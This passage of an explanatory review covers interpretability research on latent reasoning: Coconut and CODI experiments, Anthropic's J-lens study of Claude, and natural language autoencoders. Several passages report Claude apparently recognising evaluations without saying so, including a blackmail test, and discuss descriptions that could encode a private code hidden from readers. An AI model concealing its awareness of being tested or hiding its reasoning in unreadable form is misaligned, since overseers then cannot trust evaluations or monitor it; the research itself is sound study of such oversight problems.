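Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trace the collapse to pretraining. They mixed randomly chosen tokens in equal parts and fed them to Pythia-1B, a small open model. However many tokens they mixed, the logit lens showed the probability concentrating on a few tokens in the last layers. In a copy of the model with random weights, the probability stayed spread out. Checkpoints from training showed that the collapse developed gradually, presumably because a model that has to predict one token at a time learns to concentrate probability on one.

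A confident last layer doesn't prove that the mixture is gone, though. A model undecided between "the butler" and "the cook" can still be confident that the next word is "the". The last layer has to choose that word, and the model may still hold both hypotheses elsewhere.

This objection applies less to the country-name experiment on Claude, which tracked the latent states themselves. The blends tended to settle on one country from about 38% of the way through the model, long before the layers that determine the output word. However, Claude, QwQ-32B and Pythia were not trained on blended inputs, so these results provide little evidence about models that learn to reason with latent thoughts.

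### Right answers without the thoughts

Coconut does learn to use latent thoughts, but when it is fine-tuned from a pretrained model, it doesn't need them on ProsQA. In the removal test by Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, the GPT-2 version solved 99.0% of the problems with or without them. The logit lens showed that the final answer was already the top candidate in the first thought. In a GPT-2 model that wrote out its steps, the correct next step was the top candidate until the end, when the answer overtook it. Coconut seems to compute the answer while processing the question and then just carry it through the latent thoughts.

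*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) reached the same conclusion for Coconut and CODI, using GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Cutting the latent thoughts short almost never changed an answer on two logic benchmarks, while models that wrote out their steps needed 47 to 98% of those steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also trained models that could answer in three ways: directly, after written steps, or after latent thoughts. On ProsQA, Coconut was as accurate when answering directly as it was with latent thoughts, and CODI's two scores were within 0.4 percentage points of each other. A GPT-2 model trained only on questions and answers scores 76%, compared with 98% for Coconut, so that gap must come mainly from training on worked solutions.

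The apparent breadth-first search therefore needs another explanation. Aswal and colleagues built a filler-token control that solved 95.4% of problems, compared with 98.0% for Coconut, and its probabilities spread out and narrowed in the same way. When they kept the feedback but mixed up the stages of training, the pattern reversed.

The training stages alone could produce this appearance of search, because they teach Coconut to write the third step of a solution after two latent thoughts. If it has to continue from "Every" at that point, it will produce candidates for the third step whether or not the thoughts did any searching. The thoughts also barely changed from one to the next. Aswal and colleagues found no better way to predict a thought than to copy the previous one, which is hard to reconcile with a search that keeps reaching new possibilities.

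The thoughts could still influence the answer. Amplifying the directions to which errors were most sensitive changed many more answers than amplifying random directions, but only at large multiples of their normal strength. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also found exceptions to the general pattern in 17 of 500 problems, which Coconut solved only with its thoughts. On these problems, the lens gave about 70% of its probability to categories that were neither the answer nor a sensible next step. Seventeen problems are too few to tell whether these thoughts are mixtures of poor guesses or contain something that the lens doesn't show.

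### Small networks trained from scratch

The best evidence for mixtures comes from small models that learn ProsQA with no pretraining. In one run by Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, a two-layer model scored 94.5% with its latent thoughts and 13.8% without them. The lens showed the correct next point in the lead, with a good deal of probability left for its wrong neighbors. Averages over three further runs show how the result depends on the number of layers:

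| Layers | With latent thoughts | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.0% | 30.9% |
| 4 | 96.9% | 33.2% |
| 8 | 83.4% | 67.9% |
| 12 | 71.7% | 54.4% |

Deeper models depend less on their thoughts, probably because they have enough layers to find some answers while reading the question. The runs vary widely, and one twelve-layer model scored 91.2% with thoughts and 34.1% without them.

Guessing between the two candidates would give a score of 50%, so models that scored 14% or 31% must often have named neither. Removing the thoughts evidently disrupts these models as well as depriving them of information. But the drop in scores, the lens results and the attention patterns that Zhu and colleagues found are together good evidence that small networks can learn to reason with mixtures.

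Pretraining can't be the whole reason fine-tuned models don't develop mixtures. Some of the small models first learned to solve ProsQA with written steps, and they still developed mixtures when they switched to latent thoughts. Perhaps GPT-2 is already capable enough before fine-tuning to find a shortcut, so training doesn't push it to learn anything else.

Accuracy also depends on the model's width. The puzzles for these small models use a vocabulary of 40 tokens. In the construction by Zhu and colleagues, each vector has three blocks with at least one dimension per token, so it needs at least 120 dimensions, plus some for position. Two-layer models with 128 dimensions scored 67.1% and hardly used their thoughts. Accuracy reached 91.6% at 384 dimensions and 96.7% at 768. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues made the models deeper and narrower while keeping the total size at about 15 million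 parameters, accuracy fell from 96.0% with two layers to 72.4% with twelve.

A language model has far fewer dimensions relative to the size of its vocabulary. GPT-2, with 768 dimensions for its whole vocabulary, could still hold a mixture of a few tokens at a time, but it could not represent the clean sums in the proof.

### Arithmetic that shows its work

Latent thoughts matter much more in arithmetic. Aswal and colleagues removed them from models based on GPT-2 and Llama and tested the models on GSM8k school math problems. On GPT-2, Coconut's accuracy fell from 35.7% to 7.7%, and CODI's from 41.8% to 25.6%. On Llama, Coconut's fell from 33.2% to 12.1%, and CODI's from 44.6% to 23.5%. The Coconut variant with mixed-up training stages was an odd exception, improving from 30.8% to 39.1% on GPT-2 without its thoughts.

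In these cases there is a computation, and much of it is legible. Dilgren and Wiegreffe analyze a problem about someone who takes 10 minutes per crossword and 5 per sudoku, and solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The expected steps are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. In Coconut's thoughts, the logit lens first shows 3 and 10 ranked just below a formatting marker, and then 30 ranked at the top. Two thoughts later, 5 and 8 appear in the same way, followed by 40. Then 30 returns near the top, and the last state gives 70.

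To do this at scale, they wrote a program that works backward from the answer. It looks for each number in an expected solution among the ten highest-ranked tokens of some latent thought. The numbers going into a calculation must either appear before the result or come from the question. The program found a complete solution in 93% of the problems that the GPT-2 version of Coconut answered correctly, and in 65 to 71% for the other three models.

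Much of that success depends on the numbers from the question. When every number had to appear in a latent thought, the figure was 65% for Coconut on GPT-2 but only 8 to 17% for the other three models. Those models mostly store results and leave the original quantities in the question, where later layers can access them, so their latent thoughts alone seldom contain a whole solution.

Chance doesn't explain the matches. When the program looked for solutions to other problems, it found the best of five only 2 to 8% of the time. It also found a correct solution in 24 to 36% of the problems the model answered wrongly, usually with an incorrect one encoded more strongly, so these thoughts may be actual mixtures of correct and incorrect solutions.

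CODI appears to store intermediate values in fixed positions. Cywiński, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?* that it stores them in its third and fifth latent thoughts. The GPT-2 version that Aswal and colleagues examined likewise alternated between results and formatting tokens. The Llama version they examined did not, so the layout may depend on the base model.

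### Checking a solution nobody supplied

The search for expected solutions can't explain a wrong answer, and it would miss a valid method that the researchers hadn't listed. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore built a second procedure that starts from the thoughts. It takes the highest-ranked whole number in each thought and lists the calculations that could have produced it. If the number is 30, candidates might include 10 × 3 and 25 + 5. To choose between them, the procedure edits the question. If changing 3 crosswords to 4 changes the thought's top number to 40, then 10 × 3 passes the check.

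They made three such edits for every candidate. For Coconut on GPT-2, at least one edit worked at every step in 93% of correctly answered problems, and all three worked in 67%. Success rates were up to 62 percentage points lower when the model's answer was wrong. Across the models, the procedure typically verified a solution for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones. Coconut was much harder to read on Llama than on GPT-2, by up to 49 points, while CODI changed little between the two.

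A verified solution of this sort is a single line of reasoning in familiar terms, like an ordinary chain of thought without the words, rather than a mixture or a new concept. Aswal and colleagues similarly found that a latent thought in arithmetic rarely showed more than one intermediate result at once. The models that Deng and colleagues trained to blend words may behave differently, but standard Coconut and CODI show little sign of parallel solutions on the one task where their latent thoughts clearly matter.

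The edits show that a number in a thought depends on the question. They don't show that the model then uses the number, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't claim that it does. The filler-token control is a reason for caution, because its states displayed correct intermediate results more often than CODI's did, yet it solved only 26.4% of the problems, compared with CODI's 41.8%. However, when Aswal and colleagues moved all the latent thoughts from one problem into a GPT-2 run on another, they recovered much of the first problem's answer, for both Coconut and CODI. The thoughts therefore carry something the model uses, and they also contain readable numbers. The replacement test could show whether those numbers are what the model uses.

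In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) extend the evidence to models with up to eight billion parameters. They trained a linear map to turn latent thoughts into a model's states when it writes the corresponding steps. The mapping raised the thoughts' cosine similarity to those states by 0.61. When they read the thoughts directly through the output map, the top token matched the written step 38% of the time. They conclude that latent thoughts are compressed, faithful encodings of reasoning steps.

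"Faithful" seems too strong. A map trained to predict written steps keeps whatever the two kinds of state have in common and discards the rest, so it can't show that the rest is unimportant. Removing every latent thought changed only 10.7% of the answers, which suggests that much of the computation happened elsewhere. Moving a whole sequence of thoughts from one problem into another changed 2.5% of answers. A single small step in the direction that most favored the correct answer had more effect, changing 24.1%. But that direction comes from the answer itself, and following it doesn't require knowing what the thought means.

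### What a search for words can miss

These experiments found no concept that people lack, but they were unlikely to find one. Most tested GPT-2 or a one-billion-parameter Llama model on school arithmetic or a puzzle about categories, which can be solved with human concepts alone. None tested a looped model, the kind OpenAI reportedly built.

The training also favored familiar content. Coconut and CODI learn from solutions broken into human steps, and Deng and colleagues designed their model's latent thoughts to be blends of words. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that their encouraging results may be due to this training, and that models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining could be much harder to interpret.

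The methods for reading the models' latent reasoning were even narrower. Dilgren and Wiegreffe could verify solutions only for 460 problems in which every number was different and fit into one token. Their procedure covers only whole numbers and basic arithmetic. If a model tracked an unnamed quantity, the procedure would either miss it or, if it resembled a number, label it as an ordinary calculation.

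Even with the numbers from the question allowed, the first search failed to decode the reasoning behind 7 to 35% of correct answers, depending on the model. Ordinary explanations should be considered first. A model may combine two steps in one pass, use a solution missing from the list, or rank a number eleventh, just outside the top ten. For three of the four models, the ten highest-ranked tokens held at least 90% of the probability in a typical problem, but CODI on Llama needed about 5,000 tokens to reach the same share. Such a wide spread could come from a broad mixture, from noise, or from content that has no token.

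The influential directions that Aswal and colleagues isolated are more promising, because their method finds them without needing a name for them. The researchers leave open what these directions mean and suggest checking next whether a few J-lens words can describe them.

A list of tokens can hold a high share of the probability without covering much of the vector. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so a component that raised every token's score by the same amount would leave the list unchanged, and one that raised them by nearly the same amount would hardly change it. Coconut feeds the whole vector back in as the next input, so later layers could respond to that component even though the logit lens does not show it.

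## What lies outside the word-like part of an activation

To find out what a list of words leaves out of a latent state, researchers need to split the state into its word-like part and the rest, then test both. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic did this with the J-lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026. They studied the unwritten computation within a single pass through the layers of ordinary Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models don't feed latent thoughts back as inputs, so the results apply to latent reasoning models only by analogy.

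### One direction for each token

The logit lens applies the output map to a middle layer as if that layer already used the coordinates of the last one. The J-lens first estimates how the remaining layers would translate the state:

1. Take a text and change the latent state at position *t* and layer ℓ by a tiny amount. Record how the final state changes at that position and at every later position *t′*. The table of these rates of change is called a Jacobian.
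2. Average the tables over positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. This gives one matrix per layer.
3. Multiply that matrix by the output map *U*. Each row of the product is the J-lens direction for one token.

In symbols, the averaged matrix is

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h^{(L)}_{t'}}{\partial h^{(\ell)}_{t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

If $J_\ell$ were the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the result would be the logit lens.

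In a single text, a small change to the state might make a word more likely only because of the surrounding sentence. Averaging over many texts removes most of these local effects and leaves the words that the state generally makes more likely, immediately or later.

The later positions are important, since versions of the J-lens restricted to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gives the example of a model that reads the name "Michael Jordan" and retrieves "basketball" and "Chicago" right away, before it needs them. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word but may well come up later, so a lens that covers later positions can find it.

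### The word part and the remainder

Since unlimited sums of word directions can produce any vector, Gurnee and colleagues allow only a few directions and no negative weights. They write a latent state as

$$h = \sum_{i \in S} a_i v_i + r, \qquad a_i \ge 0, \quad |S| \le k$$

Here $v_i$ is the J-lens direction for token *i*, *S* is the set of chosen tokens, and *k* is usually 25 or less. An algorithm picks the directions one at a time and adjusts the weights to fit. The sum is the word part of the state, and *r* is the remainder. The J-space is the set of all such sums.

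Claude typically has about 25 meaningful word directions active, but only in layers between about 38% and 92% of the way through the model. The first third of the layers has almost none. Even where the 25 are active, they explain at most 10% of the variance after subtracting what the same number of random directions would explain.

It isn't clear how many ideas these 25 directions represent. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, puts the capacity at a few dozen concepts. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the neuroscientists Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues suspect this is too high, because several words can describe different aspects of one thing. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six showed up in the J-lens at any point, and only one or two in any single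 layer. In the same set of commentaries, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors from the research organization Eleos point out that the count could be too low, since it leaves out any concept without its own token.

### A small part with a large effect

Gurnee and colleagues then tested which part Claude uses. They had extracted a vector for each concept by asking Claude to talk about it, and they split each vector into a word part and a remainder. They asked Claude to think of a sport and name it. While Claude worked on its answer, they replaced the sport it had picked with another, using either only the word parts of the two sports' vectors or only the remainders.

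A second test used questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" Claude has to infer "spider" from the web, then "8" from "spider". When the researchers swapped the J-lens direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered "6". For 90 such questions, they averaged states from differently worded prompts that implied the same intermediate concept, split each average into two parts, and swapped each part separately.

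| | Naming an item | Two-step recall |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in the word part | 6–7% | 10–15% |
| Success when swapping the word part | 59% | 61% |
| Success when swapping the remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Success when swapping the remainder, with the relevant word directions held fixed | 0% | 6% |

A swap succeeded in the naming test if the new item became one of Claude's five most likely outputs, and in the recall test if the new answer became the single most likely output. The last row suggests that the remainder works mostly by changing the word directions in later layers.

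The naming result looks more lopsided than it is because the researchers rescaled both parts to the same length before swapping them. The remainder is naturally almost four times as long, since variance measures squared length and the word-like part has 6.5% of the variance. Extra length probably wouldn't have made much difference, though. In a related test, Claude had to report a concept that the researchers had injected into its states, and the remainder seldom produced a correct report even at several times the strength.

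A more serious problem is that the J-lens selects directions for their effect on later words, so some of their influence on what Claude names follows from how they were selected. Butlin and his co-authors raise a similar concern about the finding that these directions influence many parts of the network. The recall test is better evidence, because "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer. But both tests used familiar, named concepts. They show that Claude relies on word directions when it reasons with such concepts, but they can't show whether it would rely on them as much when reasoning with a concept that has no name.

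Claude's unwritten reasoning depends heavily on the word-like part of its activations. The researchers deleted the ten most active word directions at each position across a range of layers, except those for words Claude was about to say. Claude still wrote fluently, and it classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. But in the most extensive version of the test, its two-step recall fell to nearly zero. Its performance on school math problems fell much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly.

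Even so, when the researchers traced what influenced Claude's answers through the layers, most of the influence passed through the remainder. This may not contradict the swaps, because exchanging "spider" for "ant" tests what makes the answer 8 rather than 6, while tracing also counts whatever makes the answer a number.

### Results on other models

Nanda and two collaborators tried the J-lens on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open Chinese model. Their tests on translation and typos gave results similar to Anthropic's, but their tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because of experimenter error or because the model is weaker than Claude. In two-step recall, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept.

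That last result allows a simpler explanation of the swaps. The directions for "France" and "Paris" may both contain something like general Frenchness, so replacing "France" with "China" could change the answer by inserting part of "Beijing" directly, without a second step of reasoning. In Claude, however, swapping the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, which is hard to explain this way. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy, and finds the overall evidence for a working memory in Claude compelling. He regards the J-lens as a useful approximation to that memory, though it misses some concepts and returns some that aren't there.

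An independent attempt to use the J-lens on GPT-2 was less successful. The logit lens ranked the model's own next token higher than the J-lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. This is weak evidence against the J-lens, because it isn't meant to predict the next token and was also the worst of three lenses at that task on Claude. But on GPT-2 it was worse even at identifying words up to five tokens ahead, where it should have had an advantage. The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, and the attempt didn't test intermediate steps that the model leaves unwritten. Still, many latent reasoning experiments use GPT-2, and the percentages measured on Claude may not apply to it.

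### Grammar and bookkeeping

Much of what lies outside the word-like part of Claude's activations seems to be routine information about the text. The evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, whose features don't depend on a list of words. Gurnee and colleagues took a million of these features from the middle of the model and measured how strongly the J-lens linked each one to a few tokens. They used excess kurtosis, which is high when a few scores are far from the rest.

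A feature for numerical limits scored 20.9, and its top tokens included "limit" in several forms and languages. Features for the loop variable in a program that counts down and for section headings in academic papers each scored 0.3, and a feature for the first digit of a page range in a citation scored 0.5. The top tokens for these low-scoring features were unrelated to what the features appeared to represent. Even in the layer with the most word-like features, such features made up only about 15% of the dictionary, not counting those that simply promote the next word.

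This is a share of features, not of variance, but it shows how misleading a large remainder can be. A feature can lie outside the word-like part and still be described in words, as with "the first digit of a page range", which anyone who has used a bibliography can understand.

The remainder can also represent a property independently of the word for it. When the researchers showed Claude some JavaScript and told it to imagine that the code was Python, the word direction for "python" became much more active. A probe for Python code, with its word part removed, hardly responded to the instruction but did respond to actual Python code. Similarly, a sentence in the past tense strongly activated a probe for tense, while "past" stayed far down the J-lens's list. In these cases, the remainder represented ordinary facts about the text, and the word part represented what the task asked Claude to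 consider.

The labels can be wrong, however. One feature was most active on technical hoaxes and April Fools' papers about such things as neutron capture and the expansion of the universe. Someone who didn't notice they were hoaxes could reasonably have labelled the feature "technical exposition", but the J-lens returned "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". The feature was also active on a contrived test in which Claude had an opportunity to blackmail someone. Suppressing it reduced the number of runs in which Claude remarked that the scenario was a test from 28 to 10 out of 50. A feature with no clear link to any word can't be checked in this way, so some of the "bookkeeping" might be something more interesting.

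### Concepts that take several tokens

Some of the remainder is there only because the J-lens has one direction per token. "Photosynthesis" is several tokens long in Claude's vocabulary, and the best the lens could do in one example was "phot". To cover longer words, the researchers built a template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote passages that led up to the word and stopped just before it. They averaged the latent states at the ends of these passages and computed a direction for the word *w*:

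$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

Here $\mu_w$ is the average state for that word, $\mu$ is the average state over all passages, and $\Sigma$ describes how the states vary. The small term $\lambda I$ keeps the calculation stable. The formula gives the direction that best separates passages leading to this word from the others.

This lens did find "photosynthesis". When the researchers swapped the direction for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" in a question about the composer of *Swan Lake*, Claude gave the composer's nationality as German instead of Russian. On a larger set of questions, the J-lens did much worse as the intermediate concept got longer, while the template lens performed about equally well at every length. However, the template lens sometimes returned the final answer too early, and researchers have to choose its word list in advance.

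Another version, the oracle lens, uses a trained model to propose short phrases whose directions together approximate the latent state. When a user casually mentioned taking a dangerous dose of Tylenol, the phrases included "this dosage be toxic". In Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, ten four-token phrases explained 31% of the variance in the latent states. That figure can't be compared directly with the 10% for single tokens, because the researchers first rescaled the states to reduce the influence of the directions in which they vary most. Still, it shows that familiar phrases can describe a good deal of what these states contain.

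Nanda's work on Qwen illustrates how the choice of vocabulary affects what falls outside the word-like part of an activation. Qwen has single tokens for several Chinese expressions that take a phrase in English, including 什么意思, roughly "what meaning". The J-lens often returned these tokens when Qwen processed puns, poems, crossword clues and other ambiguous text. Steering the model away from them made it less likely to recognize a pun or continue a rhyme, although deleting them had little effect. These results are preliminary, and steering can disrupt a model in other ways. If the results hold up, Qwen represents something like "work out what this means". With an English vocabulary, that concept could easily have ended up in the remainder and seemed to have no name.

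A longer word list wouldn't capture how concepts relate to one another. Butlin and his co-authors suggest that a model might have separate representations for a dog that does something and a dog that has something done to it. Both would appear in the list as "dog", just as a list of murderers and weapons doesn't show who used which weapon. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that the J-lens treats the word-like part as a bag of separate concepts.

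### Counting without numbers

When a text has lines of a fixed width, a model that continues it has to know roughly how many characters the current line contains, or it will break the line in the wrong place. Claude does this well. The researchers gave it eleven such passages and three different tasks. For one of the passages, the results were as follows:

| Task | Number words in the J-lens | Answer | After swapping counts in the forties for the sixties |
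|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | None | Line breaks in about the right place | No change |
| How long is the line? | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| What is the first letter of that number? | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

The count affects Claude's behavior in all three tasks, but it appears as number words only when the question calls for them. In the first task, Claude uses the count even though the J-lens detects none of it in the word part of the activation. The count is still a quantity simple enough for a child to work out, the number of characters in a line.

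The J-lens may handle numbers poorly. In another experiment, swapping one country for another changed Claude's answers to questions about it in 42 of 48 cases, while the same kind of swap with small numbers never worked at normal strength. The researchers don't know whether Claude computes with small numbers outside the J-space or whether the lens has the wrong directions for them. In the line-length tests, though, the same swap changed the answers to both questions. The directions were evidently good enough to control the count when Claude used it in word form, which strengthens the evidence that they don't affect line breaks.

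Claude also appears to split the work of a single arithmetic problem between the word part and the rest of the activation. When it was given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, its word directions included 21, 42 and finally 49. Swapping the directions for 4 or 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition apparently took place outside the word part and only its result appeared there. For the multiplication, a direction for "doubled" contributed to 42, and replacing it with "tripled" changed the answer to 70. Claude may have combined "plus" and "7" into a single operation in the same way, but no token means "add seven", so the J-lens would have no direction for it.

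### Noise and dark matter

Some of what lies outside the word part may not be information that Claude uses. The J-lens directions are estimates, so part of a word's own content can end up in the remainder. If the lens's direction for "soccer" had a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the direction Claude actually uses, the word part would explain 25% of a pure "soccer" vector, and the other 75% would be in the remainder. This probably happens to some extent, but it can't be the main explanation in the naming test, because a remainder full of misplaced "soccer" content should have changed Claude's answer more than 5% of the time.

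Sparse autoencoders also fail to reconstruct part of a latent state, and researchers sometimes call this error "dark matter". It is smaller than what the J-lens leaves out, at 15% of the variance for the trained dictionary that Korznikov and colleagues tested on Gemma-2-2B. Gurnee and colleagues likewise report that tracing Claude's computation with word directions leaves much more unexplained than tracing it with a sparse dictionary. Much of what a list of words misses therefore seems to fit into dictionary features, though a dictionary feature doesn't necessarily have a known meaning.

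The rest isn't necessarily noise. Dictionaries tend to miss rare directions, as they did in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial test, so a real model's dark matter could contain rare features. We can't tell from the size of the error whether any such features are familiar or new.

### Room for a new concept

None of these experiments found a concept that people lack, and none was designed to look for one. The swaps started from concepts with names, and the autoencoder analysis relied on descriptions of when each feature is active. Gurnee and colleagues couldn't make sense of the J-lens's top tokens at some positions. They don't know whether these tokens reflect noise, concepts without single-token names, or content that they failed to recognize.

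The line-break count is a familiar concept, but it is absent from the word list, it affects what Claude writes, and changing the relevant word directions doesn't disturb it. A novel concept would have the same properties. Researchers who found such a feature in a latent reasoning model would therefore still have to show that no short description lets people predict it before claiming it was novel.

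Nanda argues that words should be most useful to a model for concepts that many parts of the network produce and use. Those parts benefit from sharing one direction for each concept, much as programmers agree on a standard format for exchanging data. A concept that only one part produces and one other part uses doesn't need the shared format. A quantity that is useful for a single kind of problem, which seemed the most plausible sort of new concept, might therefore be especially likely to lie outside the word-like part.

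According to the researchers, Claude's shared format resembles words because a language model can act only by producing tokens, so it is convenient for its internal representations to be close to tokens already. They predict that models able to generate images could develop a visual part of the workspace as well. By the same logic, a model that feeds vectors back to itself benefits less from keeping its intermediate results close to words, because the next step can use them in any form. Nanda expects that after a lot of training in latent reasoning, a model's representations may drift away from directions that correspond clearly to human language. Tools like the J-lens would then be less reliable on the models where people most need them.

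## Translating an activation into a paragraph and back

Unlike a list of words from the J-lens, a paragraph can show which words go together and explain a concept that has no token of its own. This makes it a more generous test of whether people can express what a latent state contains. But the paragraph is hard to check, because nobody knows in advance what the state contains.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) proposed an automatic check in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One model describes the activation in English, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. They call the pair a natural language autoencoder, after the autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then restores it.

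### Training on the rebuilding error

Both models start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a latent state in the place where a word's embedding would normally go, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that the state came from. It reads the description and produces a vector. If *h* is the original state, *z* the description and *R*(*z*) the rebuilt vector, training minimizes the average squared distance between the two vectors:

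$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, which makes a description more likely if it led to a good reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2\right]}$$

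Here $\bar{h}$ is the average state. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average every time, and a score of 1 means it is perfect.

An untrained copy of the model has never received a latent state as input, so it writes nonsense when given one. Training therefore begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads text snippets and guesses what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each one, and the verbalizer and reconstructor learn to match these guesses with real states. This usually gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Training on the reconstruction error then raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models. A penalty kept the verbalizer's writing close to the style it learned in the warm start.

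### From rabbit to mouse

Claude Opus 4.6 completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". The descriptions of its state at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited one of these descriptions, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They turned the original and edited descriptions back into vectors and added a scaled-up copy of the difference to Claude's state. Claude then ended the second line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, choosing each about equally often. Some of the other lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

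Adding a difference leaves the rest of the original state in place, including anything the description missed. Replacing the whole state with the vector rebuilt from the edited text is a stricter test. This replacement did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme, perhaps because the plan is spread over several layers or positions. On Claude Haiku 3.5, an older and smaller model, it consistently produced "mouse" when the researchers replaced the state at the layer where earlier research had located the plan. In that case, a vector built entirely from a paragraph was enough to carry the plan, though a plan to rhyme with "rabbit" is a familiar idea.

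In another experiment, the user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt implied a reward for even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and added the resulting difference in activation at one position. This made odd answers more common, and had more effect than adding a random vector. They take this as evidence that the description had captured a belief. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out that the edit might work like an extra instruction in the prompt. The activation could then represent the task's instructions, or a leaning toward one kind of answer, rather than a belief.

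### Right theme, wrong details

One description of the couplet also quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Such inventions are common, but they usually fit the subject. For example, when given a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the text did not mention. For Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about a text's theme were true, compared with 28% of claims about named people, places or works and 24% of claims about details. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, recommends reading the descriptions for themes and confirming anything important by other methods.

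The themes can still be informative. For 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, the descriptions suggested that Claude knew it was being tested, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Claude hardly ever mentioned this in its answers. Šekrst and Geld object that a state that only tracked the test's artificial format would produce the same pattern. That seems fair, but "this looks artificial" is as familiar a concept as "this is a test".

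*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that descriptions contain real information. Bazzani and Mossing tested how accurately Qwen3-8B, a small open model, could identify a writer's age group, a writer's native language and the historical period of a book. With almost every phrasing of the question, Qwen was more accurate when given descriptions of its own latent states than when given the text itself. The states evidently held familiar facts that Qwen could not report directly.

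Bazzani and Mossing also reduced the number of false claims by adding a short final training stage in which another model rewarded true statements and penalized false ones. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

### The assistant who knows the clue

Even if an autoencoder could rebuild every latent state perfectly from fluent English, and every description were true and used words with their usual meanings, it wouldn't follow that the states contain only concepts people already have.

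Suppose the detective has an assistant who has worked with her for so long that he reacts to the same nameless clue. She sends him a plain account of a room, including the position of the chairs and the condition of the lock. As he reads, he pictures the room, notices the clue, and forms exactly the same suspicions. Her account has recreated her state of mind in him without naming the clue, which a stranger reading the same account would miss.

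The reconstructor starts as a copy of the model's own layers, so if the model has a novel feature that responds to a certain kind of text, an ordinary description of that text could activate the same feature in the reconstructor. In the extreme case, the verbalizer could copy out the input, and the reconstructor could recompute the activation from it. The Claude descriptions sometimes quote the input, but they are too short to reproduce the long texts used in training.

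Copying doesn't appear to be the main method in a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B either. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) scored the autoencoder's reconstructions on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Reconstructions from the descriptions scored 0.84, while those from the original text scored only 0.27. Part of this gap arises because the reconstructor learned to read descriptions, not raw text. The result makes wholesale copying unlikely, but a short summary could still prompt the reconstructor to supply a concept that the summary never mentions.

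Šekrst and Geld also distinguish identifying a model's internal state from explaining it. Both "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" pick out Texas, but only the first helps explain how a model gets from "Dallas" to "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. If a reconstructor recovered Texas equally well from both phrases, they would get the same score. Šekrst and Geld accept that the "mouse" experiment shows that the word points to something Claude uses. But the researchers who ran it learned this by changing Claude's state and watching the rhyme, and could not have learned it from the rebuilding score.

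### Training on falsehoods

The words in a description might not have their usual meanings. If the verbalizer wrote "teapot" whenever a text was about law, and the reconstructor learned to turn "teapot" back into law, their score would not drop. The objective measures only the distance between two vectors, so it permits a private code. In some of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' early runs without a warm start, the descriptions became garbled while the score kept rising. A code made of fluent sentences would be harder to notice than garbled text.

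In the summer of 2026, researchers tested how much the descriptions depend on the warm start. They used Anthropic's released code to train autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 documents, and changed only the guesses Claude wrote. In one version, Claude ended every guess with a call for the destruction of Carthage. Training removed this sentence from every description within 100 steps, probably because it took up space and was the same for every state.

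False statements were much more durable. In another version, the researchers told Claude to write nonsense that was related to the text but untrue. At the end of training, they collected descriptions of 1,000 new texts, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged how many of the claims were plausible, meaning true of the text:

| | Ordinary guesses | False guesses |
|---|---|---|
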